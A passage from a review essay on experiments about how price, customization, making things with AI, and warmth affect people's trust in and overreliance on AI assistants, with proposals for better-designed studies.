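The program was the same for everyone, but people who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, and it answered more positively in return. Their higher ratings may therefore partly reflect better conversations. A price could have a similar effect if people who expect more from an expensive assistant ask it more detailed questions and get better answers. Zewe reports that the researchers worried flattering descriptions could lead users to follow incorrect advice, but the experiment did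 not test this.

### Choosing the smaller model

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, studied a choice much like the one between a company's basic and advanced models. They offered 365 British adults two fictional models, both called GREGALE, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

The researchers randomly assigned 173 participants to see an energy rating as well. The five-star model had a poor rating of F, and the three-star model had a good rating of B. In this group, 68 people (39%) chose the three-star model, compared with 9 of the 192 people (5%) who saw only the stars. Participants then used their chosen model to plan a week's holiday for two on a budget of £2,000.

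Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction and the quality of the answers on seven-point scales. The quality questions were about whether the chatbot's responses were always accurate, correct and reliable, so they measured trust fairly directly. The table shows the results for people who had seen the energy ratings.

| | Chose five stars | Chose three stars |
|---|---|---|
| People | 105 | 68 |
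| Median satisfaction | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Median perceived quality | 5.33 | 5.00 |
| Median number of prompts | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Both differences in ratings were statistically reliable but modest. In a random pair with one person from each column, the person who chose five stars would give the higher quality rating about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. The number and length of prompts did not differ reliably, so there is no sign that people who trusted the model less questioned it more, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference in how people used it.

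Klesel and Messer attribute the lower ratings to a placebo effect, in which people who expected worse answers thought they got them. The underlying model was the same, so a real difference in capability cannot explain the gap. But participants chose their own model, so the gap could also be due to selection. To reduce this problem, Klesel and Messer compared ratings only among people who had seen the energy ratings. These people all had the same information, but those who chose different models could still differ in other ways. The energy ratings had more influence on people who cared about the environment, who may also be more critical of AI in general.

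Randomly assigning the energy ratings allows a cleaner comparison between everyone who saw them and everyone who didn't. Seeing them raised the share of people choosing the three-star model by about 35 percentage points. If that choice lowers a person's quality rating by half a point, the average for the whole group should fall by about 0.17 points. This comparison still assumes that the energy ratings affected opinions only by changing which model people chose. If individual ratings typically vary by about a point, 365 people are too few to detect such a small difference reliably. A better test would assign the star ratings at random and not let participants choose a model.

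The experiment also had no group without star ratings, so it cannot show whether five stars raised people's opinions or three stars lowered them. It did not include prices or planted errors. Nobody was going to take the holiday, so a poor plan would have had little consequence, and Klesel and Messer caution against applying the results to medical, legal or financial decisions.

### From labels to subscriptions

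These experiments make it plausible that a high price or an impressive label raises trust in an AI assistant, but they provide much less evidence that either increases overreliance. Most measured satisfaction, pleasure or performance, and none recorded whether people accepted an AI's wrong answers more often. The drug experiment comes closest to testing this, because participants misjudged evidence they had seen themselves, but it involved neither an AI nor the participants' own money.

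Some extra trust in paid versions may also be justified, since they often run better models. The gap between models can be large. Klesel and Messer cite two sizes of GPT-3 that scored 25.9 and 43.9 on a broad test of knowledge.

It is also unclear how long such an effect would last. Participants in these experiments typically saw the price or description shortly before making their judgments, and some saw it throughout the task. A subscriber may see the price only when the monthly payment goes through, and may use the assistant hundreds of times between payments. That experience could replace the impression the price gave them, but only if they find out when the assistant is wrong.

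### The missing experiment

To test whether price causes overreliance, researchers would need to give everyone the same model, assign price labels at random and plant errors in the answers. For example, they could tell one group that the assistant is free, tell another that it costs $200 a month and give a third no price. Participants would answer 20 tax questions, see the assistant's answers and then give final answers, earning money for each correct one. The assistant would be wrong on six questions, and participants would not learn their results until the end.

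The researchers would write the assistant's answers in advance, because in an open conversation people who expected more might ask different questions and get different answers. They would also provide the current tax rules and record who looked at them, to see whether people who accepted a wrong answer had tried to check it.

The group without a price is essential. Suppose people accept 55% of wrong answers from the "free" assistant, and 65% from both the "$200" assistant and the one with no price. With only the first two groups, researchers might conclude that a high price causes overreliance, when the "free" label had made people more careful. They would also need to compare how often each group accepted right answers, in case the "free" label had made people reject more answers, right or wrong.

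Participants might reasonably believe that the "$200" assistant runs a better model. To rule out this explanation, the researchers could tell half of each priced group that the price was random and everyone had the same model, then check that they understood. If these participants still accepted more wrong answers from the "$200" assistant, price would be influencing them even though they knew it was irrelevant. The researchers could ask the other half how accurate they expected the assistant to be, and compare their estimates with the accuracy of real models at those prices.

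The researchers could separate the effect of the price people see from the effect of the money they spend by having a random half of each group pay a small fee out of money they had earned earlier. The fee would have to be the same whatever price they saw, and participants would need to know it was separate from the advertised price.

Planting several errors would also make the experiment more affordable. If each person judges m wrong answers, and the correlation between that person's decisions is ρ, the number of people needed is

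(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

times the number needed when each person judges only one. With six wrong answers and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is one third. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 65% to 75% would then take about 110 people per group instead of 330, and detecting a rise from 65% to 70% would take about 460 instead of nearly 1,400. These numbers apply to a comparison between two groups, so testing whether payment or knowledge of the random price changes the effect would take more people.

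## Experiments on customizing an assistant

Customizing an assistant takes time and effort rather than money, and it gives the user some control. Several years before chatbots like ChatGPT became common, researchers studied how such control affects people's use of statistical forecasts.

### Adjusting an algorithm's forecasts

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to reduce people's tendency to abandon an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could earn up to $5 for accurate predictions. They could rely on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

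Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. That rose to 76% when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions. Participants who could make changes also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control people needed in order to choose the model. Of those who could not change its predictions, 47% chose it, compared with 71% of those who could move them by up to 10 percentiles and 68% of those who could move them by up to 2. Those in the last group who chose it moved its predictions by 1.33 percentiles on average, a trivial change to a forecast that is typically off by 17.5.

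Control over the model's predictions affected people's behavior more clearly than their opinions. In these two experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the groups did not differ notably in their confidence in the model or their estimates of its error. In a third experiment, participants first made ten predictions using a randomly assigned method. Those who could modify the model's predictions were more satisfied, more likely to think the model was superior, and more likely to choose an algorithm for later predictions. They may have thought better of the model because they had used it in a way they liked.

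In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) found much the same with a different task. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Of those who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who could not adjust them. The average error was 109.5 bikes in the first group and 128.3 in the second. Showing people how the model worked made little difference to how many chose it (64%, compared with 60% of those who were not shown).

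In both studies the model usually beat the participants, so giving them some control reduced underreliance. Control might also make people rely more on a poor source. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use the predictions of a non-expert, an earlier participant, if they could modify them.

People have to look at a forecast before adjusting it, whereas users customize an assistant before seeing its answers. The shopkeeper who wrote two pages of standing instructions may feel she has already done her part, and so read the answers less carefully. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which letting people choose and set up a forecasting model made them more satisfied and reduced their later adjustments. Fewer adjustments often help, because people's adjustments tend to make algorithmic forecasts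 worse, but they also mean fewer corrections when the model is wrong.

### Credibility and checking with Gemini

*Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*, by Lee, Hua and Alayoubi, describes a Penn State University experiment that directly tested whether customizing an assistant makes people less inclined to check its answers. The researchers had 194 people give Google's chatbot Gemini four set prompts, each containing a controversial health question that might make people suspect misinformation. One group did not customize the answers, a second was free to explore the customization options, and a third was told to use them. Everyone then answered questions about the experience, including whether they intended to fact-check Gemini's answers.

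Lee and colleagues found that customizing Gemini made people feel more in control, which increased their satisfaction and made Gemini seem more credible. They had predicted the effects on control and credibility, but they also expected greater credibility to reduce people's intention to check what Gemini said. Credibility did not affect that intention, and people who felt more in control had a stronger intention to check.

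These findings come from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third. Let *a* be the effect of customizing on the sense of control. Let *b* be the increase in the intention to check that goes with each extra point of control, among people in the same group. In the simplest version,

total effect = direct effect + *a* × *b*

where *a* × *b* is the indirect effect. Suppose customizing raises the sense of control by 0.5 points, and each point goes with 0.4 points more intention to check. The indirect effect is then 0.2. If customizing also made people less inclined to check for some other reason, with a direct effect of −0.2, the total would be zero. The result for control therefore doesn't establish that customizers intended to check more overall.

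Another weakness in *b* is that Lee and colleagues randomly assigned customizing but could not randomly assign a sense of control. People who are good with computers may feel more in control of Gemini and also be more willing to check its answers, even if feeling in control doesn't make them more willing to check. Lee and colleagues adjusted for how often people used generative AI, how familiar they were with it, their attitude towards it and their trust in it, but other differences may remain.

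In *Make your own*, Wald, Heyselaar and Bosse (2021) had 171 people chat with a bot for ten minutes about their interests. Before the chat, 81 of them chose the bot's name, gender, nationality, appearance and interests, and a researcher secretly edited its messages to match these choices. Customizers rated their trust at 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.32 for the others. The difference of 0.36 was not statistically significant, and the published averages imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8.

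Yet the indirect effect on trust, through how human the bot seemed, was 0.34, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.58. This is nearly as large as the whole difference but looks much more certain, because it relies on the strong link between ratings of human-likeness and trust. Participants gave both ratings after the same conversation, so anyone who enjoyed it may have rated both highly, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

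The Gemini experiment also measured what people intended to do, and saying that one will check an answer takes far less effort than checking it. Participants had just read about health controversies, so they were probably already thinking about checking. An ordinary answer about deducting a van from taxes might not make people as suspicious. Even people who do check may miss the mistake because they look in the wrong place or stop too soon.

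### Choosing a chatbot or getting someone else's

When people like a customized assistant better, it may be because they chose its features or because those features are better. *SmartEats*, by Liang, Wang and Luo, illustrates the problem. In the study, 214 people discussed their eating habits with a GPT-4 assistant that recommended dishes. Of these, 112 could make it extroverted or introverted and casual or formal, and could add a description of up to 30 words. For the other 102, the researchers assigned the personality and style at random, using each option equally often.

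Among people who could choose, 81% picked the casual style, while about half of the other group were given it. Higher ratings from the first group might therefore mean only that most people prefer a casual assistant, whether or not they chose it themselves.

A yoked control solves this part of the problem by giving the control group the choices that other participants made. Chen, in *Tailoring Your AI Friend*, let 85 people choose the name, gender and personality of a companion chatbot. Another 82 people received chatbots that matched those choices, assigned at random. Both groups used much the same mix of chatbots, so a feature that everyone likes could not explain a difference between the groups.

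Personal taste still could, because choosers get the version they want while people in the control group get the version that somebody else wanted. If Liang and colleagues had used a yoked control, about 81% of the control group would have had a casual assistant. Assuming that their tastes matched the first group's, the share who happened to get the style they preferred would have been

0.81² + 0.19² ≈ 0.69

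or about 69%, compared with 50% under even random assignment and 100% among the choosers. To separate choosing from fit completely, researchers could ask everyone what they prefer some time beforehand, then give part of the control group their preferred version without saying why.

Chen found that being able to customize the chatbot had positive indirect effects on people's opinion of it, their enjoyment and their intention to use it again, through several perceptions, including a sense of control and of similarity to the chatbot. These estimates depend on the same kind of assumption as the Gemini results, because Chen did not assign those perceptions at random.

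Wald and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Xiao and colleagues falsely told some participants that the system would use their stated preferences to find the most suitable agent. These participants rated the agent as more likeable, trustworthy and useful, and their false belief mattered more than whether the agent looked professional or like a cartoon. They believed that the system had personalized the agent for them, not that they had customized it themselves, but the result shows that people can trust an assistant more because they think it suits them, even when nobody has tailored it.

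In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) tested a kind of customizing that has no obvious bearing on accuracy. Some of their 162 participants wrote a short description of an avatar, such as a wise old owl in reading glasses, and an image model drew it. Others picked a ready-made animal or had no avatar. All then chatted with a companion bot for ten minutes. People who had created an avatar rated their rapport with the bot at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for those who had picked one.

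However, neither group differed reliably from people with no avatar, so it is unclear whether creating an avatar helped or picking one did slight harm. The avatar made a reliable difference to only one of seven outcomes, rapport, and that result (*p* = .013) would not survive a strict correction for seven tests. The effect on trust was not reliable (*p* = .089).

The bot also adjusted its language to match that of half the participants, without telling them. These participants were less satisfied than those whose bot kept a steady style, and they rated their bot as less adaptive. Brandt and Wang suggest that the style changes made the bot seem inconsistent. Findings about customizing may therefore not apply to assistants that adapt by themselves.

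### Following the recommendation

Liang and colleagues recorded what participants thought of the dietary assistant. A week after the conversation, they asked participants what they remembered and whether they had followed the assistant's advice. The ratings below are on a scale from 0 to 6.

| | Could customize | Could not customize |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant's style | 4.67 | 4.22 |
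| Trust in the assistant | 4.50 | 4.19 |
| Quality of its dietary suggestions | 4.94 | 4.64 |
| Accepted recommended dishes | 98% | 97% |
| Accepted the first recommendations | 88% | 90% |
| Tried the dishes or similar food, among those who remembered them | 23 of 41 | 17 of 31 |

All three ratings were reliably higher among people who could customize, but acceptance hardly differed. It had little room to rise, because nearly everyone in the control group also accepted a recommendation. The follow-up is also a weak test, because its figures are consistent with customizers being anywhere from about 22 percentage points less likely to 24 points more likely to try the food.

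Some of the extra trust may have been justified. Customizers volunteered background information about twice as often as non-customizers, in 0.92 answers each compared with 0.43. Such information, for example that a user's family eats at irregular hours, can make the assistant's advice more suitable. Participants also had little reason to reject a dish that sounded pleasant, so their acceptance is weak evidence of whether customizers would accept a false statement.

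The increase in trust in the dietary study (0.24 standard deviations) is about the same size as the unreliable one that Wald and colleagues found (0.23). Combining the two gives an effect of about 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.04 to 0.44. The two results are therefore more consistent than their significance tests suggest, and together they point to a small increase in trust.

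The largest experiment on customizing found no such benefit. *Customizability in Conversational Agents and Their Impact on Health Engagement (Stage 2)* (Paul, Bartmann and Clark, 2024) is a registered report in *Human Behavior and Emerging Technologies*. It randomly assigned 2,437 people to four groups. One group could choose a health chatbot's personality from four summaries, another could choose its gender, name and avatar, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The bot then recommended that they complete a cognitive training exercise.

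Being able to customize the bot made it seem more similar to the user, but changed neither people's experience of it nor whether they followed its recommendation. If the groups were about equal in size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.11 standard deviations for each kind of customizing. In the Gemini experiment, a difference between two of the three groups would have to be about 0.5 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. Paul and colleagues' null result is therefore stronger evidence than most of the positive results from smaller studies.

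People who thought the bot was more customizable also found it more likeable and useful. The researchers measured this perception but did not assign it, and people who like a bot may rate it highly on everything, including how customizable it is. A study that only asked users how customizable their assistant felt could easily have mistaken this association for an effect of customizing.

Paul and colleagues' result does not rule out that customizing an assistant affects whether users accept its wrong answers. A user might trust a health bot more and still not want to do an exercise, because exercises take effort, whereas accepting an answer saves effort. The result does count against the idea that choosing a name and a face makes people generally more compliant.

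The results differ considerably by outcome. Several small studies found that people liked an assistant more after customizing it, although Paul and colleagues found no change in experience. Trust also seems to rise slightly. The evidence on whether people check an assistant's answers comes from their stated intentions and, if anything, suggests that they check more after customizing it. None of the chatbot experiments found a reliable change in whether people followed recommendations, but Dietvorst and colleagues raised the use of a forecasting model by at least 21 percentage points.

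This contrast may be due to what people controlled. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could change the predictions that decided their pay, while Paul and colleagues' participants could change only a bot's personality and appearance. Standing instructions fall somewhere in between, since they can affect the content of every answer. They may also encourage or discourage scrutiny, depending on what the user asks for. Some customizers surveyed in *I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) wanted an AI that would push back.

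### Forgiving a customized assistant's errors

*Exploring the Impact of User-Participated Customization in Experiencing Chatbot Failure* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on customized chatbots that fail. According to Skjuve and colleagues' account of it, people who had customized the AI felt a stronger sense of ownership and were more forgiving of its failures. This fits the theory of psychological ownership.

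The finding suggests how customizers might treat the assistant's next answer. It doesn't show that they miss more errors, because users can forgive only errors they have noticed. Forgiveness can be reasonable if the user's unclear instruction caused the mistake and they can fix it. It can also keep people from abandoning a good assistant after one failure. It becomes a problem when users excuse errors that should lower their opinion of the assistant.

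Suppose the shopkeeper has checked 20 of her assistant's tax answers and found 19 right. Of the next ten, four are wrong, so the assistant has now been right 25 times out of 30, or 83%. In the earlier example with a $540 penalty, she should accept answers without looking up the rules only if the assistant is right at least 85% of the time, so she should now start looking them up. But if she blames the four errors on her own instructions and leaves them out, she counts 25 right out of 26, or 96%, and keeps accepting the answers. She may be right to do so if her instructions did cause the errors and she has corrected them, but if the cause is that the assistant has outdated tax rules, she is overrelying on it.

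However, people who blame themselves for an AI's failure are not always willing to use it again. *Falling out with AI-buddies* reports four studies in which people saw an AI assistant as either a partner or a servant. Those who saw it as a partner were more inclined to blame themselves when it failed, but less willing to use it again. These studies were about people's relationship with the assistant, not customizing it, so they don't directly contradict Song and colleagues. But they show that taking some of the blame and continuing to rely on an assistant are separate reactions.

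Trust can also be poorly matched to performance when people train an AI themselves. In *Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership* (Dalangin, Gordon and Roy, 2024), people taught an AI to play Tetris by giving it feedback on each trial. Increases in trust correlated with satisfaction during the training, but not with how well the trained AI played. Well-calibrated users should trust a better player more. However, the lack of a correlation is only suggestive, because it could also arise if the trained AIs all played about equally well.

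Customizing may make people worry less about errors in chatbots too. Skjuve and colleagues cite research by Hannig and colleagues (2025) in which being able to customize an AI increased trust and reduced concern about hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes present as fact. This reassurance is justified if the user has told the assistant to quote its sources and then reads them, but not if the user has only changed the assistant's name or tone.

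Researchers could plant errors in an assistant's answers to test whether people who customize it miss more mistakes. They would write the assistant's factual claims in advance and let participants change only its style, so that customizing could not affect accuracy. A yoked control group would use settings that other participants had chosen. Some errors would be plain factual mistakes, such as citing a lapsed tax rule. Others would follow from a faulty instruction that the customizers had helped to write and the control group had only received. If customizers missed more errors only of the second kind, the most likely explanation would be ownership, much as writers may overlook mistakes in text they regard as their own. If they missed more of both kinds, customizing would have made them less critical of the assistant in general.

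## Experiments on making things with AI

Users put effort into an assistant when they customize it, and into the product when they write a plan or a report with it. In the second case, they have to look for mistakes in something they partly made. Before chatbots were common, researchers studied how people judge flat-pack boxes, paper frogs and Lego models they had made themselves.

### The IKEA effect

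In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named people's tendency to overvalue things they have assembled. In their first experiment, 52 people either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or inspected an identical pre-assembled one. They then bid for the box under a random-price method like the one in the stock-forecast experiments. Builders bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents. The boxes were all the same, so builders were not bidding more for a design that suited their taste.

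The second experiment used origami. People bid 23 cents for frogs and cranes they had folded themselves, while other people bid 5 cents for the same pieces and 27 cents for pieces by experienced folders. Sentiment could explain why people bid more for their own work, because a person may want to keep a crooked crane without thinking it is any good. Norton and colleagues therefore asked 14 more students to bid for their own cranes and to guess what the average student would bid. They bid 19 cents and guessed 21, which suggests that they misjudged what their work was worth, although the group was very small. The distinction between sentiment and misjudgment matters for AI, since someone can be fond of a business plan and still see its faults.

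Effort alone did not produce the effect. In the third experiment, 118 people bid on their own small Lego set and on a partner's.

| What the participant did | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received a set already built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built the set | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built the set, then took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only people who built a set and left it assembled bid reliably more for their own. In a fourth experiment, with 39 people, those who finished an IKEA box bid $1.46 for it, and those who had to stop two steps early bid $0.59. An unfinished box is worth less to anyone, but these needed little work to finish. Norton and colleagues concluded that people value their labor more only when it succeeds. If the same is true of documents, the shopkeeper would judge her business plan most leniently just after completing it, which is when most people proofread.

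These experiments were small, so replication matters. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth, 2017) found the effect again, and its results suggested that psychological ownership causes it.

### When the AI does most of the work

An assistant can write a whole business plan from a one-sentence request, so the user has little work of their own to value. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 250 British adults to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. On seven-point scales, the participants rated the AI-assisted work lower for effort (3.86 versus 5.39), quality (4.92 versus 5.38) and how much it would be worth (2.83 versus 3.19).

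These ratings count against the idea that people are especially proud of what they make with AI, but they don't rule out an IKEA effect. Norton and colleagues' builders might also have valued a box they made from raw timber more than one they made from a kit. Testing for the effect requires comparing the value people place on a text they produced with AI and on the same text produced by somebody else. Carson and colleagues' participants also recalled two different works, and the one they made alone may actually have been better.

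Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Interventions*, tested directly whether a chance to put in more work increases ownership. They asked 300 people to name a goal, such as walking more or eating healthier food. For 240 of them, a language model built an app to help with that goal. Half of this group could ask for up to three revisions. The model also received some participants' answers to questions about their interests and motivation.

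| | No revisions allowed | Revisions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Model knew only the goal and chosen features | 2.88 | 2.80 |
| Model also knew the person's interests | 3.49 | 3.16 |

The figures are average ownership ratings on a five-point scale, with 60 people in each group. People who could revise their app spent about 10 minutes longer on the study but did not feel more ownership of the app. Ratings were highest among people who had told the model about themselves and then accepted what it built.

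This doesn't fit well with the idea that effort creates attachment, but the revisions often went badly. Each request made the model rebuild the entire app, which could remove parts the user liked. Norton and colleagues' theory predicts no extra attachment when labor fails. Groups of 60 are also too small to rule out a modest effect. Ownership averaged 3.49 among people who made one revision and 2.57 among those who made three, but people who disliked their first app probably asked for more changes.

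### Ownership and the length of the prompt

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, measured how users' sense of ownership changes as they contribute more of the text. Participants produced stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. They wrote one story alone and generated the others by writing prompts of different lengths for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. After each story, they answered four questions about ownership, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

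| What the participant wrote | Experiment 1 (31 people) | Experiment 2 (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of at least 3 words | 1.80 | – |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | – |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| Prompt of 175–200 words | – | 4.70 |
| Prompt of 200–250 words | – | 4.54 |
| The whole story, without AI | 6.29 | 6.19 |

Longer prompts restored some of the lost sense of ownership, but the gains stopped once the prompt was about as long as the story. In the first experiment, people spent nearly as long writing a 150-word prompt as they spent writing a story alone (8.4 minutes versus 9.5) and found it about as mentally demanding, but they still felt much less ownership than when they wrote alone. Control over the final wording probably matters too, since the model rewrote even the longest prompts.

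*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports similar results for two other kinds of AI writing help, which lowered people's sense of ownership by 1.03 and 0.85 points. Personalization restored 0.43 points. People may still put their name to text that doesn't feel like theirs. Joshi and Vogel describe an experiment in which Draxler and colleagues asked people to sign postcards that an AI had written. The signers felt little ownership but did not list the AI as an author.

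A follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026), made short prompts tedious to send. To send a prompt of fewer than 150 words, participants had to hold down the submit button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Among 29 people, the median ownership score was 28 out of 100 with an ordinary button, 41 with the delay and 47.5 with the slider. One participant felt slightly more connected to the story after moving the slider because "I sort of had to work for it".

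Moving a slider doesn't improve a story, so this comment sounds like pure effort justification. The experiment can't confirm that, because people also wrote longer prompts with the slider and the delay (medians of 49 and 35 words, compared with 15). Everyone also used the ordinary button first, so practice could have contributed.

In a second experiment, 30 people received AI suggestions for expanding their prompts. Median prompt length rose to at least 150 words with both the delay and the slider, but participants did not feel reliably more ownership than in the first experiment. People who found a task more mentally demanding tended to feel more ownership. In the first experiment, this correlation was 0.5, compared with 0.28 between prompt length and ownership.

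### Who leads the work

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, varied the assistant's role. They recruited 502 people in Britain and analyzed results from 486. Participants had to invent new uses for car parts such as cameras and speakers. In one group, the assistant took an idea of at most ten words and rewrote it. In two other groups, it asked questions or offered suggestions, and the user developed the idea. A fourth group could chat freely with GPT-4.1, and a fifth had no AI.

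| | Ownership (1–7) | Quality, rated by experts | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.11 | 2.68 | 57 |
| AI asked questions | 5.71 | 2.96 | 60 |
| AI offered suggestions | 5.24 | 2.78 | 58 |
| AI rewrote the idea | 5.03 | 3.11 | 41 |
| Ordinary chat | 4.99 | 2.70 | 50 |

The assistant's rewriting produced the best ideas, but people felt little ownership of them. Answering questions preserved much more ownership and also improved quality. Maier and colleagues also found that people felt more ownership with questions than with rewriting when 640 other people invented products for students.

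In the first experiment, mental workload accounted for only 3% of the variation in ownership scores, a much weaker link than Joshi and Vogel found. People who received suggestions worked about as hard as those who answered questions, but their ownership scores were closer to those of the rewriting group.

Maier and colleagues also examined 20 conversations from each AI group. In the rewriting group, 90% of people accepted the assistant's version without developing it further. Although they felt little ownership of the text, they evidently didn't treat it as a stranger's work that needed editing. But accepting it was usually reasonable, since the rewriting tended to improve ideas and the text contained no planted errors.

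### Does ownership reduce checking?

Users who feel that a text is theirs may read what they meant to say instead of what is written. But they may also care more about getting it right, and they know best what it was supposed to contain. Most ownership experiments did not measure checking or errors, so they cannot show which tendency is stronger.

*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) reports a survey in which people described tasks they had done with AI. For tasks they felt were their own, 42% said they could definitely have done the work without AI, compared with 63% for tasks they felt less ownership of. This gives some reason for concern, since people can feel strong ownership of work they may be poorly equipped to check. But one person quoted in the paper did not feel the output was "mine" because they did not know enough about the topic to evaluate it.

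Ownership may also affect whether people act on what an AI has written. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) reports that people felt less ownership of AI-written goals, and those who felt more ownership were more likely to start acting on their goals. Someone who feels that an AI's plan is their own might be more willing to carry it out, whether or not the plan is sound. But the study did not randomly assign ownership alone, so people may have felt more ownership of goals they already intended to pursue.

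*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) measured what people missed, but not ownership. Participants planned four events, such as a staff retreat and a camping trip. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see a plan that ChatGPT had written, and they asked for it 81% of the time. The researchers had secretly deleted one important step from each plan. People who saw the plan included the missing step 15% of the time, compared with 30% for those who declined it.

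Confident planners were more likely to decline the advice, so selection could explain this gap. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 146 people to receive advice for two of the events and 154 to plan alone. This time they deleted three steps from each plan.

| | Received advice | Planned alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted steps that people included | 17.9% | 24.7% |
| Steps from a model answer that people included | 55.5% | 43.5% |

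The advice made plans more complete overall but made people somewhat more likely to miss steps the AI had left out. These are errors of omission, like those in the flight simulator. The gap was modest, about 7 percentage points, because people working alone also missed most of the deleted steps. ChatGPT scored the plans, which may have added some error to both measures.

Receiving the incomplete advice also increased people's confidence in the AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation after adjusting for their initial confidence. But people with more confidence in the AI were not reliably more likely to miss the deleted steps, so a questionnaire about trust would not have identified who was checking less.

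Average self-confidence was the same with and without advice, although Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that advice increases it. With advice, people's confidence after the task followed their confidence before it less closely. The published estimates imply that advice raised self-confidence by about 0.11 standard deviations among people who started one standard deviation below average, and lowered it by the same amount among people who started one above. By the last event, which everyone planned alone, the advice had no reliable effect on either kind of confidence. Self-confidence fell slightly between the first event and the last, whether or not people had received advice.

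### Opinions that writers absorb

Writing with an assistant can also change what people believe. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. Many did not notice the assistant's slant.

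Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found similar shifts on other social issues, again mostly without the writers noticing. Warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift. Suggestions shown while people were writing changed their attitudes more than reading similar arguments did, as self-persuasion would predict.

The comparison with reading is the most relevant to co-creation because it suggests that people are influenced more by words they help write than by words they only read. But these experiments concerned opinions, which have no correct answer, so they did not measure overreliance. Someone who adopts an assistant's view of social media might still notice that it has cited an expired tax rule.

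### Separating effort from the quality of the output

To find out whether making something with AI causes people to miss errors in it, researchers would have to vary the user's effort, hold the output constant and count the errors users miss. No published experiment appears to have done all three. Ahmed and colleagues randomly assigned the chance to revise, but the apps the model built differed from person to person, and the researchers measured ratings and intentions rather than missed errors. Colombatto and colleagues kept the advice the same and counted missing steps, but their participants did nothing to produce the advice.

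Pairing participants would solve the problem of unequal output. One person would write a detailed prompt for a business plan, and a randomly chosen partner would receive the resulting plan without having worked on it. The researchers would insert the same errors in both copies and pay each person for every error they found. They would deduct money for each correct passage marked as wrong, because anyone who marked everything as wrong would otherwise seem to be an excellent checker.

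The person who wrote the prompt would also know more about what the plan should contain, which could make some errors easier to spot. A third participant would therefore study the prompt, without having written any of it, before checking the plan. If the writer missed more errors than this participant, effort or ownership would be a more likely cause than knowledge of the prompt.

The same experiment could test whether completion matters as much for documents as it does for boxes and Lego. Half the writers would check the plan before adding its last paragraph, and the other half would add the paragraph first. If the second group missed more errors in the parts both groups had seen, users would do better to check their work before finishing it.

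## Experiments on warmth and attachment

People who are fond of an assistant might check its answers less. Its friendly manner might also make its answers more convincing, or friendly assistants might make more mistakes. Only checking less would be an effect of the user's emotional investment. The other two effects would come from the assistant's design, and could mislead users who feel no attachment to it. Most experiments test just one of these possibilities.

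### Anxious people and AI advice

Psychologists use the term attachment style for how a person typically relates to people they are close to. People with an anxious style worry about rejection and want a lot of reassurance, while those with an avoidant style are uncomfortable depending on others. An anxious style is different from attachment to an AI. It is a trait that a person may have without ever having used a chatbot, and people with a secure style may still be very fond of one.

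Shu, Jia and He (2026), in *Who Listens to AI?*, asked 196 people to estimate the weight of a person in a photograph. Participants then saw an estimate from either an AI or a human and answered again. The more anxious their attachment style, the more they relied on the AI's advice. Anxiety did not reliably affect how much they relied on a human's advice, and avoidant people did not reliably favor either source.

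This first experiment was correlational because the researchers measured attachment style and could not assign it. If anxious people were just less sure of their own estimates, they should have followed human advice more too. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 248 people to a priming task meant to bring secure, anxious or avoidant feelings to mind, and the same pattern appeared. This is better evidence that anxious feelings affect how people use AI advice. But if the groups were equal in size, only about 41 people had each combination of feeling and adviser, so the lack of an effect for avoidance is weak evidence that avoidant feelings don't matter.

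Shu and colleagues suggest that anxious people like AI advice because it carries no risk of social rejection. They also warn that anxious people may adopt wrong advice, but giving AI advice more weight could equally have improved their estimates.

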